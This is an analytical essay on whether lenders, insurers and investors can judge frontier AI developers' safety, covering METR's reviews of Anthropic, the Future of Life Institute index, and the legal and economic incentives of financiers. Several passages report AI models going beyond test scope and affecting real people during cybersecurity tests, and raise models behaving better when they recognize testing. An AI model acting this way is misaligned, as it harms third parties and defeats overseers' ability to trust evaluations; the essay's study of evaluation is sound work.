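A rating agency or lender that received an unpublished safety evaluation would need someone who could judge its quality. Financial analysts can check a fair amount about a developer's safety practices without knowing much about AI, but they can't tell whether the developer's tests would reveal a dangerous model or how much risk remains after its safeguards. Even specialists with unusual access to a developer have reached only tentative answers to those questions.

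### What a judgment involves

| Task | What it takes | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the safety framework | The current version and earlier ones | A financial analyst |
| Check that staff followed it | Test records, release dates and incident logs | An auditor with access to the developer's records |
| Judge whether the tests would detect danger | Full methods and results, and ideally the model itself | AI evaluators with confidential access |
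| Estimate the remaining risk | All of the above, plus a view of how the model might behave outside tests | AI evaluators, who may still disagree |

Anyone who reads loan contracts for a living can read a safety framework and find important changes between versions. By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. An analyst could have found those changes without any training in AI.

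Checking that staff followed the framework requires the developer's records, which can be wrong even when the developer is honest. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its automated filters. The gap affected Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks. A lender who asked about the filter during those months would have received an honest but incorrect answer.

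Anthropic also missed one of the incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It searched about 141,000 test records and announced three incidents in July 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, while collecting records for METR, staff found a fourth in a set the search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The prospect of outside review seems to have improved the company's own checking, which is a good argument for lenders to require such review.

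Judging the tests themselves is much harder. A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use, so a good result could mean either that the model is safe or that the test missed a problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing goals their developers did not intend, but lists this problem among the limitations of its argument.

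That case consists of eight claims, many with a probability expressed in words. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. If one does, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A reader who takes these words to mean 1% and 70% would put the chance that a model has such misalignment and the safeguards fail at 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Another who takes them to mean 5% and 55% would get 0.05 × 0.45, or about 2.3%. The second estimate is more than seven times the first, although both readers accept everything Anthropic wrote.

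Specialists have no agreed way to settle such differences. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI developers is premature because companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could check. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training merely taught the models to score well.

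### What METR could establish at Anthropic

METR reviewed the August risk report twice, with very different access. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on the company's safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public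 evidence suggested.

METR, an independent evaluator, agreed that the risk was low, but its reasoning is more useful to a lender than its conclusion. A risk that is low because models are not yet capable enough could rise with the next model, and some data-center debt runs until 2045.

An earlier review followed the same pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. But it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests, persuaded it. METR also discovered that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A careful accountant could find this kind of error if given the raw survey responses.

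METR had much better access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

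METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. Its main calculation gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that not everyone on the team accepted the main conclusion.

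The public saw little of the basis for these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Brinsa notes that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

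Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would be useful to competitors. But it had given the public a firmer statement than it gave METR. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Investors who read only the public version could not learn how close the estimate was to 2 until METR published on November 5, almost twelve weeks later.

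That day METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later Anthropic told prospective buyers of its shares that it had met its threshold for AI that accelerates AI progress.

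The two assessments suggest that financiers can't expect both deep access and full publication. METR could publish its whole review in October, when it had seen only a report, but little of the most important material in November, when it had seen internal data. Lenders could avoid part of this problem by having a single adviser read the confidential version for them.

### What financiers and boards know about AI

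Few surveys measure AI knowledge in finance, and the available ones cover AI in general. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 118 banks, insurers, asset managers and other firms. 34% said they completely understood the AI technologies they used, while 46% said they partly understood them, largely because they had bought models from other companies. A bank that only partly understands its own AI will find it difficult to judge a developer's tests for biological weapons risks.

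Deloitte surveyed almost 700 directors and executives in 56 countries for *Governance of AI* (2025), and 66% said their boards had limited or no knowledge or experience of AI, down from 79% in the previous survey. They have probably learned more since then, but using AI at work teaches a director little about whether a model could hide its abilities from testers.

Financiers could hire people with the right skills, as the Norwegian fund did with its environmental specialists. The cost should not deter a large lender. An assessment like METR's, with two and a half people working for eleven weeks, would cost $550,000 at a generous $20,000 per person-week. That is about 0.4 basis points of the $14 billion of notes for the Michigan campus. But even with experts on staff, a lender can get access to a developer's internal data only if the developer agrees to provide it.

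### Ready-made safety scores

Many investors will prefer to use someone else's score. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies in the fourth edition of its index. Staff collected public evidence up to June 3 on 37 indicators in six areas, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Five companies answered. Seven independent experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the areas they knew best. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six areas to get each company's overall score, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

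| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
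| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

Every company did badly on "existential safety", which covers preparation for extreme risks from future models. Anthropic's overall grade is higher than its rivals' partly because the company discloses more. An investor worried about catastrophe should therefore look at the grades for each area before the overall grade.

Safety grades also don't indicate which companies can borrow cheaply. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, received investment-grade credit ratings in June, a month before the institute gave xAI a failing grade for safety.

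The index's main weakness, which the institute acknowledges, is that it relies mostly on what companies publish. The institute can't verify their claims independently and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also can't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose this. A developer that describes its security well but neglects it could therefore get a better grade than one that has good security but describes it poorly.

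Some indicators also depend on whether a company cooperates or agrees with the institute. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. A lender might reasonably regard answering the survey as a sign of openness, but a company can reject the ban and still test its models thoroughly.

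Each reviewer decides how to weight the indicators within an area, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. An investor therefore can't tell whether a C means that every reviewer gave a C or that half gave an A and half gave an F. The 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to act on.

These features make the index a poor basis for adjusting a loan's interest rate. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the winter 2025 edition to C, but the institute had since added a reviewer and two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use. If OpenAI's interest rate had depended on the grade, the company could have argued that only the measurement had changed. A lender would do better to use the evidence the institute publishes for each indicator, which an analyst can compare with the company's own documents.

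SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, rates a narrower subject, the quality of published safety frameworks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. In that month's edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic 2.64, OpenAI 2.10, Google DeepMind 1.76, xAI 1.23 and Meta 1.06. Both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but SaferAI ranked Meta third of the five and the institute ranked it last.

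The correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.86, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect proportion. That is high, but five companies are too few to prove much. The institute's own panel does the grading, but the institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, so some of the agreement may come from shared criteria and evidence.

### What disagreement among ESG raters suggests

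Raters of companies' environmental, social and governance performance still disagree after decades of practice. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of the main raters and found that correlations between pairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. By comparison, credit ratings from Moody's and S&P have a correlation above 0.9.

At a correlation of 0.54, funds that use different raters can end up holding mostly different companies. If one fund buys the fifth of companies that rater A scores highest, and another does the same with rater B, only about 46% of the first fund's companies will also be in the second, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. One fund may reward a company for its conduct while the other refuses to hold its shares, so the company's managers get no clear message about what to change and can advertise the more favorable score.

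Berg and colleagues traced 56% of the disagreement to measurement. For example, one rater might assess labor practices by counting lawsuits and another by staff turnover. Another 38% came from including different subjects, and only 6% from weighting the subjects differently. An investor can correct for different weights with a spreadsheet, but not for differences in measurement.

AI safety scores could easily have the same problem, because "good testing" is at least as hard to measure as good labor practices. One rater might count the dangerous capabilities tested, while another might judge how hard the testers tried to bring them out. Better disclosure might not help much. *Why Is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more, presumably because they had more to interpret differently.

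Everyone can eventually see which credit ratings were wrong, because borrowers either repay or default. Nobody can check a safety rater's catastrophe forecasts this way, because a developer with poor safety practices may go years without a serious accident. Investors who use safety scores should therefore compare at least two, read the reasons for any large difference, and avoid automatic rules based on a single score.

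### Borrowing expertise

Lenders rarely understand everything they finance, so they rely on outside experts. How far they can trust an expert depends on who pays the expert, who loses money if the expert is wrong, and what the expert can see.

| Expert | Who pays | Who bears the cost of a mistake | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent engineer | Usually the borrower, though the lenders appoint the engineer | Lenders; the engineer's liability usually has a contractual limit | Site, plans, contracts and invoices |
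| Insurer's assessor | The insurer, out of premiums | The insurer, up to the policy limit | Whatever the insurer demands before offering cover |
| Accredited auditor | The company under audit | Investors; the auditor may face lawsuits or lose its accreditation | Records within the scope of the audit |
| Government institute | Taxpayers | The public | Whatever the law or an agreement provides |
| Nonprofit evaluator such as METR | Mostly donors | Investors and the public | Whatever the developer agrees to |

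The closest model project lenders have for an AI evaluator is the independent engineer, who visits the site and confirms that the builder has finished a stage before the lenders release the next installment. This engineer is separate from the environmental consultant that the Equator Principles require. The system works well because engineers have building codes, standard tests and thousands of comparable buildings. AI evaluators have few equivalents of these. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

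Insurers' assessors have the best incentives, because an insurer loses money if its assessors overlook a danger. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on nuclear power showing that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge operators on their overall governance, not just on minimum legal compliance. Good documentation could make it easier for an operator to get insurance and financing.

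An insurer cares only about losses it would have to pay. With a $500 million policy limit, it has no financial reason to distinguish between an accident that costs $1 billion and one that costs $100 billion. Lenders could use an insurer's report to learn about ordinary accidents, but should not expect to learn much from it about catastrophes.

Accredited auditors already certify AI companies. In January 2025 one certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The auditor checks that a company has procedures for identifying and handling risks, and that staff use them. Neither the certificate nor an underwriter's check of a prospectus shows that a particular model is safe. The certificate's advantage for lenders is that they can complain about careless work to the accreditation body that supervises the auditor.

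Government institutes can run tests that an AI company might not trust a bank's consultant to run. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a test of how well Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks without its usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its normal practice then but no longer is, so expert testers can also misjudge a danger. A lender can read such findings if the institute publishes them, but it can't commission a test or decide when one happens.

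METR has the deepest known access of any outside evaluator at Anthropic. By October 2026, six of its employees had workspace and equipment in Anthropic's offices, though Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

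Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of their models. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a program at the research organization RAND, to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its government supervisor, Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

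The comparison with a bank supervisor, which Anthropic's chief executive suggested, is fair. Yet METR has repeatedly published criticism that a captured evaluator would probably have softened, including its May and October findings that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. It also discloses the terms of its work. In a September summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it.

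Gyges's point about staffing is harder to answer. METR has about 35 employees, not all of whom evaluate models. Keeping two and a half people at each of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index would take more than 22 people. If every lender required an evaluation by METR, a backlog would soon form, and developers would look for a less demanding evaluator.

Financiers could improve on METR's position by hiring evaluators on the terms used for independent engineers. The lenders would choose the evaluator, and the developer, as borrower, would pay a fee fixed in advance. The developer would have no right to dismiss the evaluator or edit the findings sent to the lenders' adviser, though it could still control what the public saw. The contract would also need to limit evaluators' liability, because otherwise few would accept the work.

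### Whether simple facts are enough

Financiers may not need to judge the danger themselves. A bank that finances a bridge leaves the load calculations to a qualified engineer and checks that they were done, that the builder has a permit, and that the insurance is valid. For an AI developer, the equivalent facts would be whether it has a safety framework, whether it has weakened that framework, whether each required test came before the release, and whether an outsider confirmed this. A junior analyst can collect these facts, two banks will usually get the same answers, and a court can decide a dispute about them.

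A lender may also learn more than expected from simple facts, such as whether a company has published a full safety framework. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute advised four of the nine companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) to publish one. Those four score 0.64 on average, compared with 1.78 for the other five. This difference accounts for about half of the variation in the scores, which seven experts produced from 37 indicators. Part of the relationship is circular because frameworks count toward the score, but a bank that asked only about frameworks would still have learned something useful for almost no money.

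Simple checks also catch dishonesty. A lender can see that a developer lied about running a test even if the lender can't judge how dangerous it was to skip it.

Developers can learn to produce the paperwork without improving their safety practices. A bank that checked only whether a developer had a safety framework would treat xAI and Anthropic alike, because both have one. The institute's reviewers read xAI's framework and found no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. Kierans and colleagues describe a much worse case in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance allowed serious safety problems to persist. They cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

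Compliance checks can also penalize the more careful developer. Suppose one developer's framework contains ten requirements and another's contains three, and each developer meets any single requirement 98% of the time. The first developer has an 18% chance of breaking at least one requirement (1 − 0.98¹⁰), compared with 6% for the second (1 − 0.98³). If lenders charge more for every breach, the first developer can lower its expected borrowing costs by deleting seven requirements. To prevent this, lenders would need specialists to write a minimum list of tests and halting conditions that applies to every developer.

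Requiring a document is most justified when it comes from someone who has seen the evidence. Lenders could ask the evaluator to state in writing what it requested but did not receive, whether its methods would have detected a higher risk, and whether its conclusion depended on the models' limited abilities. Lenders who asked this about METR's October review would have learned that the reviewers saw only Anthropic's own report, were not confident they would have detected a higher risk, and relied mainly on the models being too weak to cause a catastrophe. A loan officer who had never tested a model could understand those answers and ask for a new evaluation before the next model was released.

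## What would lead financiers to set conditions, and what stops them

A loan officer who understands an evaluator's answers still needs a reason to act on them and permission from the bank's lawyers. A safety failure can cost the developer money and damage other companies that the same financier owns or lends to. The damage to other companies may be far larger than the developer's loss, but no single financier bears much of it.

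### Lawsuits and investigations as a financial risk

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states filed separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. Florida sued in June and British Columbia in September, and private plaintiffs have filed dozens of suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built stronger protections for young users than many rivals have.

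Most of these claims concern harm to individual users, but a few relate to frontier safety. The states allege that OpenAI rushed releases with too little testing and broke a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They also warn of "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes, citing OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Iowa added a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

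The allegations are unproven, but such cases can be expensive to settle. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over a decade to settle child-safety claims by nearly all US states, according to China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI might pay much less, since far fewer states have sued it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. It sent each company a 50-page demand for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on October 26, the day the company pitched its shares to investors. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its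 models. It had also warned investors that it would probably face disproportionate government scrutiny. If that is right, part of the financial risk is political, and better safety testing would not remove that part.

Consumer protection law, like securities law, punishes false claims about safety more readily than weak safety practices, so a developer could lower its legal risk by promising less.

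Negligence law gives developers a better incentive. Kierans and colleagues point out that US courts consider which precautions were reasonable, even if few companies take them. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner at fault because the tug had no working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped an inexpensive test could not defend itself by showing that its rivals skipped it too. Nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if the operator's security was inadequate. If courts applied that rule to the earlier example of the stolen model, the developer would owe the hospitals money, and its lenders would have more reason to ask about security.

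### When a safeguard pays for itself

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer *C* a year and reduces the yearly chance of a serious accident by *p*. If the accident would cost the developer *D*, investors who own only that developer gain from the safeguard when

*p* × *D* > *C*

An investor who owns a slice of the whole stock market also bears *X*, the accident's cost to all other listed companies. For that investor, the safeguard is worthwhile when

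*p* × (*D* + *X*) > *C*

The values below are illustrative, except that *D* is the most Meta could pay under its settlement.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Reduction in the yearly chance of an accident | 0.5 percentage points |
| *D* | Cost of the accident to the developer | $18 billion |
| *X* | Cost to other listed companies | $100 billion |
| *C* | Yearly cost of the safeguard | $200 million |

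The safeguard saves the developer an average of $90 million a year (0.005 × $18 billion), so investors who own nothing else would reject it. It saves the whole market $590 million a year, so diversified investors should want it. But these results depend on *p*, which even specialists can't measure well. If the safeguard reduced the chance of an accident by only 0.1 percentage points, it would save the market $118 million a year, and diversified investors would reject it too.

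Diversified investors also own large stakes in AI companies, so anything that slows the industry costs them money. But a delay at one developer costs them less than it costs the developer, because some of the lost customers go to rivals that the same investors own. If rivals gained $100 million of the $200 million the developer lost, the net cost to a diversified investor would be half as large. The benefit would also shrink if those rivals were less careful.

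The founders who control Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic probably each have much of their wealth in one company, so the first inequality describes their interests better than the second. Most of the investors who would benefit under the second can't outvote them. Neither inequality includes injuries to hospital patients, except where a listed company has to pay for them.

Norges Bank Investment Management's fund comes about as close as any investor to owning the whole market, but its votes don't clearly follow the diversified owner's logic. IPE (2026) reported that the fund supported 73 sustainability proposals in 2025 (23% of those on the ballot), down from 160 (34%) in 2024. The fund said that many proposals seemed misdirected or immaterial. It may well be right about their quality, but if it considers only whether an issue is material to the company receiving the proposal, it leaves out *X*.

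### Why each investor waits for the others

A diversified investor who acts alone pays the whole cost of the campaign and receives only a small part of the benefit. Let *s* be the investor's share of the market, *q* the chance that its campaign changes the developer's conduct, and *k* the yearly cost of the campaign. Acting alone is worthwhile only if

*q* × *s* × [*p* × (*D* + *X*) − *C*] > *k*

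In the example, the part in square brackets is $390 million a year. An investor with 1.5% of the market, like the Norwegian fund, would gain $5.85 million a year if its campaign succeeded. With a 10% chance of success, the campaign would be worth $585,000 a year on average. If specialists and negotiations cost $1 million, the fund would expect to lose money on the campaign.

The same 10% chance is worth $39 million to all owners together, and they would probably have a much better chance than that if they acted together. But each would rather someone else paid the $1 million, because an investor who does nothing gets the same benefit per share. An investor with 0.1% of the market would gain only $390,000 even if the campaign were certain to succeed, so it would never pay for one alone.

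### Several lenders competing for one loan

Suppose a developer wants to borrow $1 billion. Several banks could each provide the whole loan and would break even at an interest rate of 5%. One bank wants a yearly safety evaluation. The evaluation and the repairs it leads to would cost the developer $3 million a year, or 0.30% of the loan. The evaluation would reduce the bank's expected losses on the loan by $500,000, or 0.05%.

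The bank could therefore lend at 4.95%, but the developer would pay 5.25% in total, so it would choose a rival that offered 5% with no conditions. To keep the business, the bank would have to lend at 4.70% and lose $2.5 million a year.

| Situation | Best offer without the condition | Developer's total cost with it | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many lenders | 5.00% | 5.25% | Loan without the condition |
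| Scarce capital: other banks have reached their limits | 6.00%, from a private fund | 5.25% | Loan with the condition |
| Every bank sets the condition | 6.00%, from a private fund | 5.25% | Loan with the condition |
| One bank abandons the common standard | 5.20% | 5.25% | Loan without the condition |

When capital is scarce, a bank can insist on the evaluation, but it can also charge a higher rate instead. Without the condition, it could charge almost 6% and earn nearly $10 million a year above its break-even point. With the condition, it could charge almost 5.70% and earn about $7.5 million. Scarcity therefore lets the bank afford the condition, but setting it would still reduce the bank's earnings by about $2.5 million a year.

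A common standard removes the risk of losing the loan to another bank, but it also rewards a bank that breaks it. In the last row, the bank that abandons the standard wins the whole loan and earns $2 million a year above break-even. A private fund that never agreed to the standard would do the same damage if it could lend at 5.20%.

Banks might still want a common standard because an accident could hurt their other borrowers. Suppose the evaluation saved the developer's lender $500,000 a year on that loan and also prevented $4 million a year in expected losses on loans to hospitals, utilities and other businesses, spread equally among ten banks, including that lender. Together the banks would save $4.5 million, more than the $3 million the evaluation costs. The developer's lender would save only $900,000, so it would not be willing to cover the cost alone.

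Large institutions are competing to make the same loans to AI start-ups, and their terms have hardly changed, according to Thomvest's *The Term Sheet That Didn’t Change (And Why That’s the Story)*. Lenders still ask for no financial covenants at an early stage. Thomvest adds that Goldman Sachs alone wants to increase its private credit book from $130 billion to $300 billion. For the largest data centers, by contrast, some banks have reached their limits on lending to one kind of borrower, so lenders there have a better chance of getting a safety condition accepted.

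Lenders who fear being the first to set conditions could adapt a term from Meta's child-safety settlement. Meta pays the full amount only if TikTok and YouTube make similar concessions, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement With 48 States Over Child-Safety Claims* (2026). A bank could announce that it will require safety evaluations once regulators, or enough other lenders acting on their own, have adopted the same requirement. It would lose no business while it waited. But the states were parties to Meta's deal, and banks that made such promises to one another could face a competition case.

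### Why lenders and shareholders want different risks

Suppose a developer owes $40 billion and would be worth $100 billion if it tested its next model fully before release. If it releases the model now, it has a 70% chance of being worth $130 billion and a 30% chance of an accident that reduces its value to $20 billion.

| Value in billions of dollars | Test fully | Release now, no accident | Release now, accident | Average if released now |
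|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 100 | 130 | 20 | 97 |
| Lenders | 40 | 40 | 20 | 34 |
| Shareholders | 60 | 90 | 0 | 63 |

Releasing now lowers the company's average value by $3 billion, but shareholders gain $3 billion on average because lenders lose $6 billion. Shareholders keep all the extra growth and can't lose more than their shares are worth. Lenders receive at most $40 billion, however well the model sells, so they would prefer the tests.

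If the developer owed only $10 billion, lenders would be repaid in full even after the accident, so they would have no financial reason to care whether it tested. Shareholders would expect $87 billion from an immediate release and $90 billion from full testing, so they would now prefer to test. Lenders are therefore a useful check mainly on heavily indebted developers. Long-term commitments to buy computing capacity act much like debt, because the developer owes the money whether or not its models sell.

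Banks may also be less cautious than this example suggests, because they earn fees when a company grows. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs had agreed on outline loan terms for the River Bend data center, which Anthropic will use, and both banks underwrote Anthropic's share offering. A banker who hopes to work on the developer's next share sale may not want to upset the developer over a safety clause in a loan.

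### Duties to beneficiaries

A US law known as ERISA requires managers of most private-sector pension plans to act in their members' financial interest. According to *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026), proxy advisers and the asset managers who rely on them could face claims for breach of duty under Labor Department guidance if they consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors in voting recommendations. The Trump administration regards these factors as non-financial. Many investors and proxy advisers reply that social and environmental issues material to a company's business affect its long-term value.

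A manager who supports a safety proposal because lawsuits could cost the developer billions should have a good defense under either view. The diversified-owner argument is legally riskier because the manager accepts a loss at one company to protect the others. One can reasonably argue that the duty covers members' savings as a whole, so a loss avoided elsewhere in the portfolio counts. But the manager would need to show the calculation, and *p* would be easy to challenge.

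Indiana and Kansas have passed laws requiring proxy advisers to disclose whether a recommendation against management is based on anything beyond financial analysis. ISS and Glass Lewis have sued over both laws, and they won a preliminary injunction against a similar law in Texas. If the laws survive, an adviser that opposes directors for abandoning a safety framework would be wise to publish an estimate of what abandoning it would cost shareholders.

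### Competition law and joint action

Investors could solve the problem of acting alone by coordinating, but competition law makes that risky. The asset manager Vanguard paid $29.5 million to settle claims by Texas and ten other Republican-led states over how it applied climate-focused voting policies to coal companies. Crozier and colleagues see the case as an example of how attorneys general can combine antitrust, consumer protection and fiduciary law against asset managers. Florida has sued ISS and Glass Lewis, alleging that their coordinated influence unlawfully restrains trade, and the FTC is investigating both firms.

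The antitrust theory in the coal case is that investors who own competing producers and press them all to cut output can raise prices, much as a cartel would. The same theory could cover shareholders who agreed to make several AI developers delay their models. The shareholders could answer that they cared about a minimum standard of testing, not prices, and that a developer whose model passed would face no delay. The Vanguard case ended in a settlement, so it does not show whether a court would accept such an answer.

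Investors have become more cautious, partly because of the SEC's 2025 guidance on large stakes. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have each divided their voting staff into two independent teams, which makes it less likely that one team controls more than 5% of a company. Campaigners now have to persuade six teams instead of three, though Crozier and colleagues find that a firm's two teams often vote the same way.

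Lenders would run less legal risk if they shared only a list of questions and each decided alone whether to lend, as signatories to the Equator Principles do. A regulator could also require the same evaluation of every large loan, which would give lenders a common standard without their having to agree on one.

### US measures against refusing bank services

In August 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against "debanking", which means refusing customers bank services because of their political or religious beliefs or lawful business activities. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, then examined the nine largest, including JPMorgan and other major data center backers. On October 14, 2026, the OCC reported that all nine had maintained policies that may have led to such refusals (*OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had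 Debanking Policies*, 2026). The affected industries it listed included coal, oil and gas, firearms, tobacco and digital assets, but not AI.

Banks' treatment of gun companies is the closest parallel to an AI safety condition. In its preliminary findings, the OCC (2025) criticized a bank that would deal with certain firearms manufacturers and retailers only if they followed what the bank considered "best practices" for sales. Another bank refused to help a firearms business with a share offering because the business's sales policies did not meet the bank's standards, according to *OCC Comptroller Gould* (2026). An underwriter that turned away an AI developer over the developer's rules for releasing models could draw similar criticism.

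The OCC also counts extra reviews and approvals as restrictions on an industry, so it might object even to a mild internal rule, such as requiring senior approval for loans to data centers whose main user has no safety framework.

The binding rules are narrower than the OCC's criticism. In April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, adopted a rule that bars the two agencies from pushing banks to drop customers over reputation risk. The FDIC (2026) defines this as the risk that the public will view a bank less favorably for reasons not clearly and directly related to its financial or operational condition. The rule applies only to the two agencies. Banks need not serve any particular customer and may still consider their reputation when making decisions, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2026).

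Banks still have reason to be careful. Lawyers at Winston & Strawn warn that the OCC could now treat steps it once considered appropriate as unlawful debanking, and the agency has said it will refer unlawful cases to the Attorney General. Comptroller Jonathan Gould said in October that he was not confident the banks' own reforms would be enough and that the OCC was considering further rule changes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has also promised to act but may run into the limits of its authority, according to Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test*.

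Gould argues that banks cut off lawful businesses because they feared headlines and protests, not because the loans were risky. He has a point, since a few very large banks could make it hard to run a business that no legislature has banned. Experts quoted in Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) saw political motives in the OCC's findings and considered reputation risk very real. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, says that reputation risks linked to the bankruptcy of a client, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, contributed to Signature Bank's failure in 2023.

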